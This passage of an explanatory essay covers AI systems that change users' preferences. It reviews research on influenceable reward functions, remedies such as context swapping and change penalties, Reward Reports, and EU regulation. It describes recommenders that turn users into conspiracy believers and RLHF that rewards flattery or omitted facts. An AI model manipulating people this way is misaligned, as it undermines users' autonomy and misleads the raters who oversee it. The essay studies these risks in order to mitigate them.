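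The comparison is less useful when a system changes what people want, because the change also alters the standard by which they judge it.

### Whose preferences count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should obey. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might also have learned to soothe her worries about her health, since that is easier than encouraging good habits for years. Alice would end up satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request.

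In ordinary RL, the same reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. The designer then has to choose which state of mind to use when scoring each step. The researchers compare eight ways of choosing and find a serious problem with each.

One option is to score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, which is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises engagement over time. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer for as long as it keeps showing them. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. The total is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that maximises the total over three or more steps will convert him.

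Scoring everything by the person's *earlier preferences* protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them when the developers measure his preferences, the system will keep him a believer and bring him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Scoring by earlier preferences can even make a system push someone away from what they will later want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant scored by that ambition urges him to become a poet and to remain one, even after he comes to hate it.

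Another test uses the preferences the person would have had without the system. This allows for ordinary growth and avoids some lock-in, but it gives a tutor or therapist no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway. It also requires working out what those preferences would have been, which nobody can observe for a person who has used recommenders since childhood.

People often understand a choice better afterwards, which is a reason to judge a change by the person's *later endorsement*. But this test gives a system the most freedom to manipulate, because it ignores what the person wanted before the change. Bob the believer, for example, will endorse his conversion. Designers could instead pick one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would have if they were better informed and free of cognitive biases. They would then have to decide what counts as better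 informed, which is much of the original problem.

The most cautious proposal compares the system with doing nothing, and requires every version of the person that the system could bring about to be at least as well off with it:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is inaction, and EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by the version of the person with preferences θ. If several policies pass, the designer chooses one where switching to another passing policy can't raise EU_θ for one version without lowering it for another. The rule permits influence that every version welcomes. In Bob's case, however, only inaction passes, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings.

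They also point out that we can't tell from the mathematics whether the influence is legitimate, because that depends on what the numbers stand for. If Bob's story involved something more wholesome than conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome.

*Consent* only partly avoids the difficulty. Someone who enrols in a language course has agreed to a change and knows its direction. Users of a video app rarely know how it might change them, and its developers may not know either. People who talked to BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot, had to agree that Meta could publish their conversations and use them for research, but this agreement didn't cover the chatbot's influence on them. Consent can also come from someone the system has already changed, as with Alice's second request. And it can't cover people who don't use the system, such as residents of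 Los Gatos who never opened a navigation app.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that the rule requiring every version's approval is too conservative, and propose five limits on how a system may change someone while it tries to improve their well-being:

- it should not deepen conflicts between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values;
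- the person should endorse the result on reflection;
- the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast;
- the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences;
- when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third limit has the clearest formula. Let Δₜ be the distance between the person's average preferences at time t under the system and under a baseline. The system must keep every Δₜ below a set maximum and their sum within a budget. The right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational chatbot, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor. They accept that "no intervention" is a poor baseline where people's habits already involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

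Combining the limits is better than using any single test. Bob's conversion would pass a test of endorsement alone, but a cap on the speed of change or the rule about factual errors could prevent it. That rule also explains why a good teacher differs from a conspiracy channel even if both change people equally. But because the third limit compares averages, a system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could pass. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the sizes of the limits and have not tested the proposal on people or in a simulation.

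The tests are more useful for finding suspicious cases than for deciding them. Few people would defend a change that someone would have rejected in advance, that rests on false beliefs and that they later regret. The chatbot therapist that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs would fail at least the first of these tests for anyone who had hoped to stop. A growing taste for cooking videos would probably pass them all.

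### Taking away the incentive

Some remedies target the incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* for systems that compete during training. If 20 recommenders serve 20 separate groups of readers, for example, each recommender moves to the next group after every step. When one recommender makes its readers easier to predict, the next one to serve them benefits, so a procedure that copies the most accurate recommenders no longer favours the one that caused the change.

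In the researchers' two simple tests, a system could gain later by making a worse choice now. Context swapping reduced this unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. It worked less well in small populations, where ten systems with selection after every step still made the unwanted choice up to 20% of the time.

In the simulated news service, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far readers changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues explain that the groups of readers grew more different from each other, so the best recommendation for one group was no longer the best for the next. Real groups of users also differ, so this failure is more informative about commercial products than the success in the simple tests.

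Developers could also shorten the horizon over which a system maximizes reward. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that this can discourage some kinds of influence and encourage others. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive for influence that is rewarded only later. For a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, where a change from one to the other can't be reversed, they prove that a sufficiently long horizon makes influence optimal whenever it leads to a higher long-run average reward. But a system with a short horizon also doesn't account for delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. A designer therefore has to know which kind of influence is the greater danger before choosing a horizon.

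### Penalties for changing preferences

A designer can instead keep the horizon long and penalize the system for unwanted changes. Carroll and colleagues did this in their 2022 simulation of a recommender, whose long-horizon version had driven users' preferences towards a single point. They rewarded a new version equally for engagement, for suiting the preferences users had started with, and for suiting the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations.

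| Preferences used for scoring | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty | One-step horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| The preferences the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| The preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |

The penalty worked as intended, and the long horizon was now an advantage because the system could plan ahead to avoid the changes. But the researchers graded the new version on the same three measures they had trained it on, so a better total is unsurprising. The result shows that a recommender can satisfy these measures together, but doesn't settle whether they are the right ones. For example, they would penalise a recommender for helping someone discover opera.

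Real companies can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. A recommender trained with this model did almost as well, with a total of 15.52 across the three measures compared with 16.05. But the model overestimated the total for the recommender that had no penalty, putting it at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so it can be used to choose between them, but not to certify that one is safe.

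The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues consider this loss slight, but a company might not. Kuaishou, for instance, changed its model for a gain in watch-time of well under 1%. The simulation exaggerates the conflict, since its designers chose a setting in which changing people greatly increased engagement, and a milder penalty would reduce engagement less. Even so, a company that competes for attention has little reason to adopt such a penalty unless its competitors do too.

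### Asking people what they want

Platforms can also choose posts using people's considered judgements instead of their clicks. Milli and colleagues did this by building timelines from tweets users said they wanted, one of the few remedies researchers have tried with real people. These timelines contained less anger and partisanship but about as much hostility, and the study did not test the effects of using them for months.

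A system trained on people's judgements can learn to influence those judgements. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters usually judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so RL from human feedback resembles the test of later endorsement. Training then rewards anything that wins the rater over, including flattery, an air of authority or leaving out inconvenient facts. Asking people again a few weeks later would catch more regret, but it would miss changes that the system itself had led them to approve of. Considered judgement therefore protects people better from their impulses than from gradual changes in their values.

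Testing whether users like a new version, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update, can miss those gradual changes. Trials can detect some of them by following users for months, and for some time after the product changes.

Such trials conflict with context swapping, because they have to keep each person with the same version for a long time, which also lets a version score higher by changing its users. Companies could reduce the conflict by using long-term measures only to reject versions that seem harmful, not to reward the version that scores highest. Repeated rejection still selects among versions, but much more weakly than copying the winner every week.

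Institutions can often address the problem by keeping better records. Police can discard the records of some incidents they discover in heavily patrolled areas, as Ensign and colleagues proposed, and hospitals can record which patients a warning affected. These measures don't require a theory of anyone's true preferences, so they may be the easiest to adopt.

### Reward Reports

All these remedies depend on knowing what a system optimises and how it has changed. Gilbert and colleagues proposed recording this in *Reward Reports*, public documents that developers keep revising while a system is in use. In their 2022 white paper, they wanted the reports to become part of external oversight in safety-critical fields, with trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations as the main readers.

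The best-known earlier form of documentation is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to describe a trained model and its performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card for each version would not be enough. Model cards don't record why the developers chose a learning method, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would prove them wrong. A Reward Report includes a changelog in which developers compare what happened with what they had assumed.

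The researchers wrote an example report for BlenderBot 3 with help from its designers at Meta. It shows the six parts of a report and how much remained unknown even about a fairly open project.

| Part | What developers record | The BlenderBot 3 example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Meta AI; training began on 15 June 2022; no single contact for feedback |
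| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures of success, further measures for oversight, and known failures | Users' votes on each message; the share of unsafe messages, for oversight |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects and how they can contest its actions | Users could vote a message down or write on the project's public code page |
| Implementation | The reward, data and algorithm, and which effects these leave out | Meta planned to retrain the model on users' conversations but gave few details |
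| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | Paid workers held 15-message conversations; few users rated messages |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, which events require an update, and what has changed | No public schedule, no defined triggers and no updates by January 2023 |

According to the entry on evaluation, users reacted positively to only about 4% of messages from the largest version of the chatbot and flagged about 1% as off-topic. If people vote only on the best and worst messages, retraining on those votes could miss most of the chatbot's problems.

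*Update triggers* are events that require developers to revisit the report before its next scheduled date. For example, a safety measure might cross a threshold, or an affected group might have the right to demand an audit. Meta's team had not defined any triggers. Gilbert and colleagues could only suggest that an update might come in response to a public scandal like the one in 2016 over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users induced to post offensive messages.

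In another hypothetical example of what a changelog could contain, California's transport department uses RL to guide self-driving cars near a motorway junction so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The designers simulate a 500-metre stretch of road. After deployment, the system earns less reward than they predicted, which triggers a review. It shows that traffic waves need more room to develop, so the designers extend the stretch to 800 metres.

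That report also publishes the reward for each moment:

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (total seconds by which cars follow too closely)

The target speed is 25 metres per second, v is the actual speed of the traffic, and a car is too close if it is less than one second behind the car ahead. A car half a second too close therefore lowers the reward by 0.05 points, the same as slowing the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. The first term also discourages collisions, because a crash ends the simulation and any further reward. A road-safety official might still want to ask about the balance between speed and following distance, and would need to see the formula to do so.

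Adoption seems minimal. The researchers wrote the published examples themselves, including those on a film recommender and a game-playing program. Gilbert and colleagues offer a template and invite contributions on their project website, but they name no company there that keeps such reports on its own products. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces students to the idea, although Lambert worked at Hugging Face when he co-wrote the paper.

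A Reward Report might have helped with the GPT-4o update, because its section on oversight would have prompted OpenAI to list the harms that the reward did not measure. The report would not have forced the company to listen to the testers who had doubts. Documentation makes it easier for others to object, but they also need some power to act on their objections.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates some of these effects. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the person makes a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", which resembles the test of what someone would have wanted without the system. It covers techniques that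 distort behaviour even if that was not their objective. But it is debatable whether a technique that a system learned by trial and error is "purposefully" manipulative, and a slow drift in someone's tastes would rarely amount to significant harm.

Article 15 of the Act deals with feedback loops in high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. If such a system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take measures against any loops that remain.

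Video recommenders and general chatbots are not high-risk merely because they influence people. The entries on policing concern predictions about individuals, so the clause doesn't seem to cover software that forecasts only where crime will occur, which is the standard example of a runaway feedback loop.

The Act originally set these high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even on the original timetable, the duties would be only four months old, so there is hardly any evidence of how regulators interpret the clause.

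### Does a frozen model escape?

Read literally, the clause on feedback loops does not apply to a frozen model, because the model does not continue to learn. But it can still be part of such a loop. If its forecast leads a bank to charge someone a high interest rate, and the person defaults because of that rate, their lower credit score becomes an input to a later forecast.

Retraining is a harder case. A company that releases a new frozen model every month, each trained on the results of the last, could argue that each release is a finished product. A regulator could reply that the system as a whole continues to learn, with engineers doing part of the work, as in "human-driven RL". The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because bias returns through the data either way. But the Act does not define "continue to learn", so the question remains open.

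Other duties in the Act apply to high-risk systems whether or not they learn in use, so they also cover frozen models, which fall outside the specific clause. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This would cover a new model trained on its predecessor's results, but the duty applies only to data used before release. Article 72 requires *post-market monitoring*, meaning that developers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

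How well the monitoring works will depend on what developers measure. If they track accuracy but not what happens to the people concerned, a self-fulfilling prediction will look like a success.

### Duties on large platforms

Recommenders fall mainly under another European law, the Digital Services Act. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU must assess *systemic risks* from the design and use of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

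These duties apply whether or not a model learns, so they cover even a frozen recommender. They also cover effects on society, which tests based on one person's preferences leave out. Their weakness is that companies are the first to assess their own risks, and there is no agreed way to measure lasting changes in users.

In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users in points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings under the law, partly because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the points scheme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok itself broke the law because its design, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations, was addictive. By contrast, the Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned misleading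 verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the effects of X's feed.

Large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. This option may come too late for people the usual feed has already influenced. On X, for example, people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to.
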